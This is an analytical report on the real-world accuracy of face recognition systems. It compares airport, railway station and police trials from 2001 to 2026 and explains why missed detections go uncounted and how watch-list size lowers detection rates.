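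The organisers also changed the gallery during the trial. According to the report, the first photographs for one of the systems were "blurred and difficult to process" and had been "dramatically distorting performance results", so the airport replaced them with a better set. This was reasonable if the aim was to see what the software could do. Steinhardt objected that terrorists do not sit for well-lit portraits, and that poor photographs may be all the authorities ever have. He was right that the replacement made the trial less like the software's intended use. The published counts do not separate the passes before the change from those after it, so the 61% may include some attempts that failed because of the blurred photographs.

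Fresno Yosemite International Airport in California installed Viisage's system in October 2001, had stopped using it by January, and removed it by 1 February 2002 in favour of Visionics's. In the Los Angeles Times' *Airport Switches Face-Recognition Systems Over Accuracy Concerns*, an airport spokeswoman gave Visionics's "higher accuracy rate" as the reason, but the contractor who ran the trial refused to release any data. According to the ACLU's *Poor Performance of Tampa's Face-Recognition Technology*, the airport had filled its gallery with criminals from the television programme "America's Most Wanted". An airport cannot count misses with such a gallery, because nobody knows when one of those criminals walks through. Willing reported that Fresno and Dallas/Fort Worth had also run tests with small groups of volunteers, with results similar to Logan's.

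Fresno's choice is therefore weak evidence that Visionics's system was the better of the two at that airport. It doesn't show that the system was good, since the company's system scored 47% at Palm Beach a few weeks later.

### The makers' claims about the airports

Viisage publicised the Logan trial while it was still under way. In February 2002 Vision Systems Design carried an announcement that Logan had become the third airport to use the company's face recognition, after Fresno and St. Petersburg-Clearwater. The announcement called the system the "most nonintrusive and effective method" of improving passenger safety. Fresno had removed the system three weeks earlier, but Viisage's chief executive, Tom Colatosti, later said that nobody had told him.

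In November 2002 Viisage went further and claimed a success rate above 90% in passenger screening tests at airports around the country (McHale, 2002, *Facial recognition takes off in airport security*). McHale described the test at Logan as still going on, although the Logan report had been complete since July. If Viisage had detected volunteers on 90% of its half of the passes at Logan, Visionics would have had to detect them on only about 33% of the other half for the total to come out at 61%. That is well below even Visionics's Palm Beach score.

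The claim came with no false alarm rate, number of passengers or definition of success, and it may have referred to a different procedure. Cameron Queeno, Viisage's marketing chief, said the company no longer filmed people as they walked by. Guards now asked each passenger to stop after the metal detector and look into a camera, which took six pictures for comparison with a list of about 1,000 people. This avoids many problems with pose and some with lighting, so a higher rate than Logan's is plausible. But when the 2002 vendor test compared posed visa photographs, Viisage's software confirmed only about 65% of genuine identity claims at a 1% false accept rate. Confirming a claimed identity is easier than searching a list, so a figure above 90% at an airport would probably have required a much lower threshold and produced many more false alarms.

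Buyers could not check such claims at the time. Logan's owner, the Massachusetts Port Authority, did not publish the July report, and in September 2002 *At Logan airport, a year of security gains* in The Christian Science Monitor reported that experts were still debating how successful the tests had been. The ACLU requested the report under the state's public records law, and the authority first refused. It later released the report with the permission of the federal Transportation Security Administration, and the ACLU published it in September 2003, more than a year after its completion.

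After the figures were released, the companies gave several explanations. Bernard Bailey, who had become Viisage's chief executive after the trial, said that changes in lighting and head position still caused errors and that airports were not the best use of the technology. "The hype of this technology got way ahead of the capabilities of it," he said. His explanation matches the causes listed at Palm Beach but contradicts what Viisage was saying ten months earlier.

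Meir Kahtan, the spokesman for Identix, into which Visionics had merged, said in Berinato's report that the Logan trial had examined whether face recognition was logistically possible at an airport and had not been a test of accuracy. This argument is weak, because the airport planted volunteers and counted misses, which is how one measures accuracy. Kahtan also told Willing that Logan had not been a fair measure because the technology was far better suited to one-to-one comparison, such as checking a passport photograph, than to searching a database. This argument is correct. The 2002 vendor test found the same gap between the tasks, and one-to-one comparison has since worked well at airports. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reported a Department of Homeland Security analysis in which the devices that match travellers to their identity documents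 were more than 99% accurate. The analysts also tested them with volunteers, and the lowest rate for any group was 98%, for self-identified Black volunteers. But the airports had bought or borrowed the early systems to search a list, so Kahtan's point is as much a criticism of the sale as of the test.

Charles Wilson, a NIST scientist who worked on the 2002 vendor test, gave Berinato the most convincing explanation. The light in the airports was poor and uneven, and the cameras hung so high that they caught faces at a steep angle. Wilson thought the systems had worked as well as anyone should have expected in those conditions, and he asked why airports kept paying for the same experiment. He blamed the gap between what the scientists expected and what the marketers expected. His view fits the evidence, but no airport had tested it by moving the cameras or lights and repeating the count.

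### Mainz

Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, improved the method in a trial with 200 volunteer commuters at Mainz central station from October 2006 to the end of January 2007. RFID Journal's *Germany’s BKA Uses RFID to Test Criminal-ID Software* (2006) described six cameras covering an escalator and part of a staircase, software from three suppliers, and a card with a radio tag that each volunteer carried. A reader detected the tag whenever its owner crossed the test zone, and these detections served as the ground truth. Such readers can be more than 99% accurate, so errors in the record could have shifted the results only slightly. A commuter hurrying for a train also behaves more like an ordinary passer-by than an employee who walks through a checkpoint 64 times for a test.

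The BKA did not name the suppliers at the time, but one was Cognitec, which had shared first place in the 2002 vendor test. The trial therefore included at least one strong algorithm.

A summary of the police report on the trial, in the European Crime Prevention Network's *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool*, put the achievable detection rate at over 60% with a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, and named one of the three systems as the clear winner. Schneier (2007), in *Face Recognition Test Results*, gave 60% as the best result and 30% as the average, depending on light and other factors. The detection rates are shares of volunteers' passes, while the false acceptance rate is a share of passers-by. The summary converted the 0.1% into about 23 people a day whom the police would have wrongly approached if no officer had checked the alarms first, which implies about 23,000 passers-by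 a day.

The journalist Carsten Schnober reported that Jörg Ziercke, the president of the BKA, considered the average recognition rate of about 30% too low to recommend the systems on the market to the interior ministry, and that the manufacturers were indignant. Ziercke was right to rely on the average, because the lighting at a station varies and the best result overstates how well the systems work for much of the day. The BKA concluded that automatic recognition of wanted people in crowds is possible only under suitable conditions, above all suitable lighting.

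The size of the database can't account for much of the shortfall. Joachim Köhler of the Fraunhofer research organisation had warned, according to RFID Journal, that accuracy falls from about 90% with 50 photographs in the database to 50% with 500. In the 2002 vendor test, accuracy fell far more slowly on pictures taken in good light. The Mainz database needed to hold only about 200 people. At that size, the best system of 2002 would have scored around 70% on visa photographs, more than twice the Mainz average.

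The police summary proposed the cheap remedy of putting something eye-catching, such as a marquee, near the cameras so that people would look towards them. It also noted that in a public place a person can get so far from the camera within one minute that officers may never find them again, a limit that no detection rate reflects.

### Berlin Südkreuz

Ten years later the German federal police ran a longer trial at Südkreuz station in Berlin, from August 2017 to July 2018. The interior minister, Horst Seehofer, said afterwards that the system had proved itself and that "broad implementation is now possible", according to DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019). The official detection rate was 76.7%, and the official false alarm rate was 0.67%.

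Members of parliament from the Left Party questioned both figures, and the government's answers appeared in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). The police had tested products from three makers. They entered photographs of 312 volunteers in the database, and, as in Mainz, the volunteers carried transponders that recorded each time they passed. The 76.7% figure was for what the police called the overall system, which combined the results of all three products. On their own, the products averaged 68.5%.

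In the combination's OR mode, an alarm from any one of the three products counts, which raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. In its AND mode, all three must agree, which lowers both. The table gives the results that the parliamentary paper reported for the two halves of the trial. The detection rates are shares of volunteers' passes, and the false alarm rates are shares of the people checked.

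| Half of the trial | Photographs in the gallery | Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good portraits | Average of the single products | 68.5% | – |
| First | Good portraits | Combined system | 76.7% | 0.67% |
| Second | Stills from the station's own cameras | OR | over 80% | 0.34% |
| Second | Stills from the station's own cameras | AND | about two thirds | 0.00018% |

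The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, said that the police had deliberately embellished the results. Intent is hard to prove, and the final report did describe the combination of three systems. But the club had good reason to object to how the police presented the figures. A reader who sees 76.7% and learns that two of the three products were "suitable for practical police use" will naturally assume that such a product detects 76.7% of wanted people. Nobody had estimated what running three systems in parallel would cost, and the government had not decided to buy them.

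The three products often missed the volunteer on the same passes. If their misses had been independent, each at a rate of 31.5%, all three would have missed the volunteer on only about 3% of passes (0.315 × 0.315 × 0.315), and the OR mode would have detected about 97%. It actually detected 76.7%, so on nearly a quarter of passes no product recognised the volunteer. The most likely reason is that the products had trouble with the same images, such as those where the face was turned away, in shadow or behind another traveller. Adding a second or third algorithm helps little when the image doesn't show the face properly.

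The higher detection rate in the second half is less impressive than it looks, because the gallery images and the test images came from the same station's surveillance cameras. The police had replaced the portraits with camera images of the volunteers to find out whether the products could work from poor photographs. When members of parliament objected to the use of the same station's cameras, the government replied that other stations had similar equipment and that it saw no effect on the test. The government did not address the position, background and light, which the two sets of images would have had in common. Gallery pictures from another station would have shown whether this overlap raised the detection rate.

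Even the official false alarm rate is uncertain. The police checked only part of the year by hand, at least seven days in most months. The government said that in those periods there were 4,397 false alarms among about 930,000 people in the first half of the trial, and 6,760 among about 2,010,000 in the second. The second-half figures match the published rate of 0.34%. The first-half figures give 0.47%, but the published rate was 0.67%, and the government's answers did not explain the difference.

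FIfF, an association of German computer scientists, criticised the design in 2017, before the results came in, arguing that fugitives could escape recognition with sunglasses, a cap or a beard, or by looking down at a phone. Members of parliament added that volunteers might look at the cameras more often than other travellers because they wanted the test to succeed. The government answered that when volunteers asked, it had told them to behave naturally, and that there was no reason to expect different results in real use. It had not asked the volunteers about their behaviour, and had tested hats and scarves only in individual samples, where they did not fundamentally prevent recognition. The critics therefore have the better case on fugitives, but their argument is about how well the results apply to real use and doesn't show that the police miscounted.

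The trial did not lead to the broad introduction that Seehofer had announced. Fortune (2020) reported that the government suddenly changed its mind in early 2020, days after the federal data protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, said that automated face recognition in public places had no legal basis.

### London, Cardiff and Chelmsford

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a trial in which the National Physical Laboratory sent volunteers to five street deployments of face recognition by British police in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The laboratory recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, with police cadets for the younger ages. About 132,000 members of the public passed the cameras during the same hours.

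The volunteers were not on the live watch list, because alerts on them would have interrupted a police operation. The laboratory saved the video and later ran it through the same software, NEC's NeoFace, against a gallery that included the volunteers and 178,000 custody photographs. The trial therefore used real streets, crowds and cameras, but the recognition took place in an office, without an operator. Compression visibly degraded some of the saved video, which may have lowered the scores slightly.

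At the maker's default threshold, the software detected volunteers on 89% of their passes. Mansfield calculated that it would raise a false alarm on about 0.017% of passes by unlisted people, or one in 6,000, with a list of 10,000 photographs, and a tenth as often with a list of 1,000. An earlier version had detected 72%, with one false alarm per 1,000 people, using lists of 2,000 to 4,000. The newer version therefore missed fewer listed people and raised fewer false alarms, which no change of threshold can achieve.

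Mansfield's trial also shows unusually clearly how much street conditions reduce accuracy. The laboratory photographed the same volunteers with ordinary cameras and phones, indoors and outdoors, including some selfies taken without instructions about pose. It then searched for them in the same gallery with the same software. In about 4,000 searches, the right person came first every time, whereas 11% of passes failed on the street. The photo searches had no threshold and the live system used 0.6, but this explains almost none of the difference, because only 13 of the 4,000 correct matches scored below 0.653. Nearly all of the loss must come from problems in getting a usable picture of a passer-by, including crowding, movement, and the need to process video in real time.

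The detection rate ranged from 83% to 94% depending on conditions at the deployments. It was lowest for volunteers under 20, but the cadets under 18 had all come on the busiest day, when taller people hid them from the camera, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of age, height and crowding. Other conditions made recognition easier. The volunteers' gallery photographs came from the same sessions as the trial, so no one had aged, and every day was bright and sunny. Many pedestrians look down at their phones as they walk, but the organisers asked volunteers not to do so while walking towards the camera, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). They otherwise told volunteers to walk normally and said that they need not look at the camera.

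For that report, published in March 2026, the laboratory replayed the 2022 video through software from another maker, Corsight. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the detection rate was again 89% of passes, and it ranged from 84% to 93% between deployments. The false alarm rate was one in 5,700 passes for a list of 18,000, but this figure is based on very few false alarms. The laboratory counted them only among the volunteers, because it could not know who the strangers were, and scaled the rate down from a list of 180,000. With 401 volunteers and about ten walks each, the published rate corresponds to roughly seven false alarms with the larger list, and three people caused all of them.

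Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, commissioned the University of Cambridge to test it on the street in the first half of 2025. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reported that 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford while the vans were in use. At the same threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watch list, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Incorrect identifications were extremely rare. Computer Weekly reported that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the study.

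The same maker's software, at the same setting, thus detected 89% of volunteers on the replayed video and 51% of actors in Chelmsford. The two tests used different streets, cameras and people, and possibly different versions of the software, because Corsight worked on improvements after seeing the Cambridge results. The 38-point difference cannot be assigned to a single cause. A wrongly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain it. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) cites advice that, by the laboratory's analysis, lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would have gained only 1.7% in identifications. The variation the laboratory measured between sites is also too small to explain the difference, since the best and worst of its five deployments were nine points apart. But those five took place within six weeks of one summer, in similar weather, on busy shopping streets, so they probably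 understate how much a detection rate can change when the police move the system to a different town.

The Cambridge test's 50.7% is the better estimate for Essex Police because the system ran live from the force's own vans, which is closer to how the force uses it. The laboratory's 89% is more useful for comparing Corsight with NEC. The force's written summary said that the algorithm performed "at a high level" in both studies, but gave neither detection rate. When the force bought the system, the supplier's evidence included results from NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security, according to an equality assessment by Essex Police (2026). The force could not have used scores from tests of that kind to predict a detection rate of about one in two from its vans.

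Essex Police resumed its deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relayed the company's report that the system had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. In the Cambridge test, actors had made it possible to count misses as well. The vans have no such volunteers in ordinary use, so the 57 arrests do not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

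## Live use among unknown crowds

In ordinary police use no volunteers walk through the crowd, so officers can check only the people whom the system flags. Let C be the number of correct alarms, F the number of false alarms and M the number of misses. Then:

share of alarms that are correct = C ÷ (C + F)

detection rate = C ÷ (C + M)

Police can count correct alarms (C) and false alarms (F), so they can work out the share of alarms that were correct and the false alarm rate. They can't calculate the detection rate, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist the system missed (M).

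### The Super Bowl, January 2001

In January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, tried face recognition on the crowd at the Super Bowl. Viisage lent its software, and Graphco Technologies built it into a surveillance system called FaceTrac with Raytheon and another contractor. The system ran from 21 to 28 January at Raymond James Stadium and in Ybor City, Tampa's nightlife district, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Viisage Face-Recognition Technology Used at Sporting Events* (2001). Cameras at the turnstiles filmed the spectators, and computers compared their faces with photographs from FBI and police files, about 1,700 of them according to CBS News' *Big Brother At The Big Game*. Time's *Welcome to the Snooper Bowl* put the crowd at 72,000, and Chachere's *Biometrics Used to Detect Criminals at Super Bowl* (2001) put it at 100,000.

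Tampa police announced 19 matches, which they told CBS News was the total for the whole week. Chachere wrote that there had been no matches in Ybor City, so all 19 apparently came from the stadium. When the software found a match, an officer compared the two faces on a screen. Nobody stopped or questioned any of the 19 people. Joe Durkin, a police spokesman, told Chachere that this was because the exercise was an experiment, while the police told CBS News that none of those identified had committed crimes that warranted arrest. The second explanation assumes that the matches were right, which nobody had established. The officer's check was weak because the software had already picked out the most similar of 1,700 faces, so the officer would have seen two similar faces whether or not they belonged to the same person.

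Later accounts described the 19 alarms quite differently. ACLU's *Firm Defends "Snooper Bowl" Technology* (2001) relayed the view of civil liberties experts that the system had ended up "nabbing" a few pickpockets and ticket scalpers, although the police had detained nobody. *This week in privacy history* (2010), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, stated that the system had identified no criminals that day. The evidence shows only that an officer accepted 19 alarms on a screen and that nobody confirmed them.

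The result could not show that such criminals had come to the game to prey on the public, although Durkin said it "confirmed our suspicions" that they would. Every alarm, right or wrong, matches a face in the crowd to someone in the gallery, and the police had filled the gallery of 1,700 people with pickpockets, con artists and others whom they expected at large events. Even false alarms would therefore have produced matches to such criminals.

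Tom Colatosti, Viisage's chief executive, told Time that the trial was "a phenomenal success" and that he would have been pleased with a single match. But 19 matches in a crowd of 72,000 is one for every 3,800 people. Visionics's system at Palm Beach later raised false alarms on as many as 0.8% of people. At that rate, there would have been more than 500 false alarms at the stadium. The Tampa count may have been lower because the operators set a high threshold, which would also have missed more of the people on the list, because the cameras captured only a fraction of the spectators, or because the officer rejected hundreds of false alarms before anyone counted. One of the companies' aims, according to Time, was to see whether the system could capture tens of thousands of faces in difficult light and from random angles. The share of spectators whose faces it captured would have shown whether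 it could, but the companies publicised the 19 matches instead.

The trial still impressed potential buyers. Security planners for the 2002 Winter Olympics in Utah saw the system in use, and their spokesman told CBS News that it "certainly has value". Tampa's police considered buying it for Ybor City.

### Ybor City, 2001 to 2003

Tampa's police eventually chose Viisage's rival, Visionics. On 29 June 2001 they began using its FaceIt software to scan people on Seventh Avenue in Ybor City, where they had installed several dozen cameras. The fullest account of the results is *Drawing a Blank* (Stanley and Steinhardt, 2002), a report for the ACLU, which opposed the technology and was urging other cities not to use it. But the evidence came from the police operators' logs for 12 July to 11 August, which the ACLU had obtained under Florida's open-records law. A Tampa detective, Bill Todd, confirmed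 the main findings by telephone.

The logs record 14 alarms on four nights in July, all of them false. Two matched a passer-by with a photograph of someone of the opposite sex, and officers dismissed three more because of obvious differences in age, weight or other features. For the rest, the operators wrote only "not subject". Todd confirmed that the system had never correctly identified anyone on the street.

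An operator had to zoom in on a face by hand before the software could process it. A reporter from the St. Petersburg Times watched an operator capture 457 faces on a Friday in July, when about 125,000 people typically visit the district, or about one visitor in 270. If the operators captured as many faces on each of the four logged nights, the 14 false alarms amount to about 0.8% of faces, close to the upper estimate for the same company's system at Palm Beach. The reporter seems to have visited when the system was used most, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher.

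After 20 July the log sheets are blank, but the system may still have raised alarms. Stanley and Steinhardt, who had spoken to the police, suggested that either the department had raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, or the operators had decided to record only genuine matches and there weren't any. The operators may also have lost interest after weeks without a match and captured fewer faces.

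The last sheet is from 11 August 2001, after which the police stopped using the system. Todd said that the department had redrawn its districts and had to train new officers, and that it planned to resume. Stanley and Steinhardt doubted that a police force would leave a useful tool idle for months for such a reason. Tampa's police gave up face recognition altogether in August 2003, which supported their doubt. According to the ACLU, the police said that it had proven "not to have any benefit to us". The false alarms alone hardly explain that decision, since three or four a night is far less work than Palm Beach's two or three an hour. A likelier reason is that the system needed constant manual zooming and never found anyone.

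Stanley and Steinhardt concluded that the software did at least as badly on the street as in controlled experiments. The logs support this only for false alarms, because they contain no information about misses, which the experiments had also measured.

Tampa's police later had more success with an easier task. By 2010 officers were photographing people they had stopped for traffic violations and comparing the pictures with 7.5 million police photographs, and IAPP counted more than 500 arrests. A driver at the roadside is close to the camera, and the officer can retake a poor picture.

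### Virginia Beach and the meaning of no matches

Virginia Beach also put face recognition on its streets. In September 2003 the ACLU reported that the city's police had conceded that the system had never matched anyone to a mug shot in its database, which could hold up to 30,000. The police still maintained that it worked. Kent Willis, director of the ACLU of Virginia, replied that the police would have said the system worked if it had caught someone, and were saying the same when it had caught nobody. Willis was right that the police had no evidence for their claim if they counted both outcomes in its favour, but the lack of matches doesn't prove that the system failed either.

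The number of correct alarms that a system should produce is

expected correct alarms = L × c × d

where L is the number of listed people who pass, c is the share of passers-by whose faces the cameras capture, and d is the share of captured listed faces that the software recognises. The product will be close to zero if any one of the three is. A useless system has a d near zero, and on an empty street, or one that no wanted person visits, L is zero.

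Ybor City shows how much the other two terms matter. Suppose that 100 of the 125,000 visitors each night were in the police database (the 100 is invented). If the operator chose faces at random, capturing one in 270 would have caught about 1.5 of these people on camera over the four logged nights. Flawless software would then have raised one or two correct alarms, and software that recognised half of the faces would have had about an even chance of raising none. The logs are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of FaceIt, but fairly strong evidence that zooming in by hand on a few hundred faces a night was a poor way to look for wanted people.

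Wanted people may also stay away because they have heard about the cameras. Stanley and Steinhardt objected that this deterrent effect depended on hiding the technology's failures from the public. They also argued that criminals would move elsewhere, and that studies in Britain had not found that public cameras reduced crime. These are good reasons not to buy a system as a deterrent, but some wanted people may still have avoided Seventh Avenue, and each one who did would make L smaller.

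The police in either city could have separated these explanations by planting a few officers in the crowd, as Palm Beach did with its employees. This would have given them an estimate of the detection rate, c × d, leaving L as the only unknown.

### London's Metropolitan Police

British police call this use "live facial recognition" and call an alarm an "alert". UK forces scanned 8.6 million faces this way last year, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The largest user is London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), which parks a van with cameras in a busy street for a few hours at a time.

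The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and had 10 false alerts, according to its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) lists 203 deployments, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests in the same period. About 99.5% of the alerts were therefore correct, with about one false alert for every 300,000 faces.

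The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026. The rows add up to 295 deployments, about 4.6 million faces (the force's estimate), about 2,880 alerts, 17 false alerts and about 1,500 arrests. The watch list usually held between 17,000 and 19,000 photographs. The false alert rate, about one in 270,000 faces, had hardly changed.

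This is a great improvement on Ybor City, where every alarm was false. It is also much better than the rate Mansfield calculated from the 2022 volunteer trial, which was one false alarm in 6,000 passes for a list of 10,000. A difference in threshold probably explains much of the gap between these two rates. Mansfield's figure is for a threshold of 0.60, and the Met's log gives 0.64 for every deployment in 2026. The higher threshold must also have caused the system to miss some people on the list, but the log does not record missed detections.

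Some labels in the log are unclear or missing. About 50 alerts appear as "true unconfirmed". On a Hertfordshire Police form from May 2026 that used the same labels, "unconfirmed" meant that nobody had engaged with or spoken to the person. If the Met uses the word the same way, staff judged those alerts correct without checking the person's identity. About a dozen more alerts have no label, including seven on one day in Bromley that led to four arrests. Neither problem changes the overall result. Even if all 50 unconfirmed alerts were false, the false alert rate would be only about one in 70,000 faces.

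The Met's claim that its errors are fair is harder to check. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the passers-by were Black. If everyone was equally likely to set off a false alert and a quarter of the passers-by were Black, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people by chance about four times in 10,000. If half were Black, this would happen about once in 18 times. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a difference between groups, but they can be enough to show that one exists. The algorithm might not be the only cause, because Black passers-by have more lookalikes on a watch list if many of its photographs show Black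 people.

Arrests are only a rough guide to the number of correct alerts, because the Met's watch list includes people who must obey conditions set by a court, and officers may stop them just to check that they are complying. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025 the police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach. In Uxbridge on 27 April 2026 all 14 alerts were correct, but only two led to arrests.

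Arrest totals also depend heavily on where the police go. At the 2025 Carnival the system led to 61 arrests. Over the same holiday weekend in 2026, the log shows 129 arrests at four sites around Notting Hill. The increase may reflect better recognition, more hours of scanning, a longer watchlist or more wanted people in the crowd, and the totals can't show which. Arrest figures from a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon have the same weakness. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reported one false alert among more than 470,000 people. The arrest rate in its title helps in deciding where to send officers, but it doesn't show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

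### Other British forces

Not every British deployment has found wanted people. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, tried live face recognition at busy London stations in 2026. By June its cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but its figures are consistent with Liang's later report, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026), which gave more than 500,000 faces scanned, one false match, no arrests from face recognition and a cost of £320,000.

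Officials scanned 2,038 faces over three days in November 2025 at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, and received no alerts, according to the government record *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reported that Sussex Police described its system in January 2026 as "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts, all correct, among 180,000 faces.

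| Force or site | Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 |
| Metropolitan Police | 6 January to 16 October 2026 | about 4.6 million | about 2,880 | 17 | about 1,500 |
| Sussex Police | three months to January 2026 | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | – |
| British Transport Police | to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
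| Holyhead port | 10 to 12 November 2025 | 2,038 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two results without a correct alert mean different things. In 2026 the Met had about one alert for every 1,600 faces. At that rate, the 2,038 faces at Holyhead would have produced about one alert, and fewer because Holyhead's list was only about a ninth as long as the Met's. One would therefore expect no alerts there even if the system worked perfectly.

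The same rate would have given British Transport Police about 200 alerts by June. Even with a tenth as many listed people in the crowd, there should have been about 20, so bad luck can't explain the result. An outsider can't tell whether the force used a very short list, listed people who seldom travel through those stations, or had badly set cameras or a badly set threshold. The single false alert shows that the system could raise an alarm, but not that it could recognise a wanted person.

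South Wales Police has used live facial recognition since 2017, longer than most forces. Peskett (2025), in *Has using facial recognition to combat crime in south Wales been good ...*, counted more than 150 deployments, 93 arrests and a cost of more than £3.5 million, or about £38,000 per arrest. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*, the yearly cost fell from £1.1 million in 2017 to about £188,000 in 2024, so later arrests cost less than this average.

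False alerts fell even faster. The force had more than 2,000 at the Champions League football final in Cardiff in 2017. By August 2025, according to Wales247, it had gone six years and more than 80 deployments without one. Newer software, like the version Mansfield tested, probably explains part of the fall, but the force may also have raised the match threshold and so missed more people. A count of false alerts can't show how much each contributed.

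South Wales Police averaged about 0.6 arrests per deployment and the Met about five in 2026, although both have used NEC's software. In Mansfield's volunteer trial, detection rates in London and Cardiff all fell between 83% and 94%, and even the older version detected 72%. These differences are too small to produce an eightfold gap in arrests. Most of the gap must come from the number of wanted people who walked past and from what officers did after an alert. South Wales mostly uses the system at major events, while the Met sends its vans mainly to places with a lot of crime.

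### Whether anyone measures the misses

British police do not count misses in ordinary use. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, wrote in a 2026 briefing that the accuracy of face recognition is assessed mainly by its false matches. Sussex's "100 percent" is an example. By this measure, a system whose only alert all year was correct would also be 100% accurate, however many wanted people it missed.

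Police forces rely on staged tests for the accuracy figures that live use does not provide. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarizes the National Physical Laboratory's work for the police. It assesses accuracy by both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which the laboratory could measure because it had volunteers.

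Privacy rules prevent the police from counting the misses afterwards. The Met immediately and permanently deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match, so nobody can search a day's faces again with better software or a lower threshold to find people the system missed. Tampa's police also discarded the pictures of spectators who had not matched. Deletion protects the great majority of people, who have done nothing wrong, but it also removes the evidence of misses. Volunteers planted in the crowd would avoid this conflict, since they can agree to the police keeping their pictures.

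Some misses have nothing to do with the algorithm. During the Hertfordshire deployment in May 2026, the operator noted a system fault at 12:15 and several complete reboots before the system was running again at 13:10. Any wanted person who walked past in that time was missed, but the miss would not appear in any count of alerts.

Even when the system runs normally, the number of correct alerts may rise and fall for reasons the police can't see. At the clock tower in Lewisham, the Met had five alerts among 7,453 faces on 7 May 2026 and fifteen among 7,158 six days later, with the same threshold and almost the same number of photographs on the list. Perhaps three times as many wanted people came on the second day, or the light or camera angle was worse on the first. Chance could also explain some of the difference. Testing with a few volunteers on each day would at least have shown the police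 whether the detection rate had changed.

How much missed matches matter depends on what the system is for. After the Metropolitan Police won a court case over its use of live facial recognition, its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that the technology "works" and cited more than 2,100 arrests and just 12 false alerts in the previous year (*Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). For a force that wants to find more wanted people, this is reasonable evidence, because every arrest is a gain even if the cameras miss others. An airport that relies on the system to keep dangerous people off a plane needs above all to know how many it misses. So does a police force choosing between suppliers, since the one with fewer false alerts may simply have a stricter threshold.

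The Met's own record is consistent with very different numbers of missed people. If its vans detect 89% of listed people, as Mansfield's volunteer trial suggested at a slightly lower threshold, the roughly 2,860 correct alerts of 2026 imply about 350 misses. If they detect only 51%, as Corsight's system did with actors in Chelmsford, the alerts imply about 2,800.

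## Calculating where the gap comes from

The best systems confirmed 90% of genuine identity claims in the 2002 vendor test, while Visionics's system matched volunteers on 47% of their attempts at Palm Beach. The press soon put figures like these side by side. Security Sales & Integration's *Facial Recognition Fails Airport Test* reported the Logan results, then cited a government score of more than 90% for one-to-one comparison. The 43-point gap between 90% and 47% has several causes. The published scores are detailed enough to separate the effect of the change in task from the effects of the other differences at the airport.

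### The harder task

Phillips and colleagues scored the best system at 90% on verification and 69% on a watch list of 300 people, using the same archive of visa photographs for both. The watch-list score fell by about three points each time the list doubled, so it would have been about 70% on a list of 250 photographs, the length of Palm Beach's. The change from verification to a watch list therefore accounts for about 21 of the 43 points.

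This part of the gap is almost pure arithmetic. Let f be the false accept rate in verification, the share of impostors who reach the threshold against a single photograph. In the watch-list formula of Grother and colleagues, one score at the threshold is enough for a false alarm. If the comparisons are independent of one another, a list of N photographs gives

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to N × f when that product is small. To hold the false alarm rate at 1% with 300 photographs, f has to fall to about one in 30,000. The 90% was a score at an f of one in 100. Moving to the watch list therefore has the same effect as running the verification test with a threshold that lets through 300 times fewer impostors.

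The two leading systems lost eight points, from 90% to 82%, when the organisers cut f from one in 100 to one in 1,000. If they had gone on losing eight points for each further tenfold cut, their scores would have been close to the measured ones:

| Photographs on the list | f needed for 1% false alarms | Estimate from the verification scores | Best system's measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 in 2,500 | 79% | 77% |
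| 300 | 1 in 30,000 | 70% | 69% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 62% | 56% |

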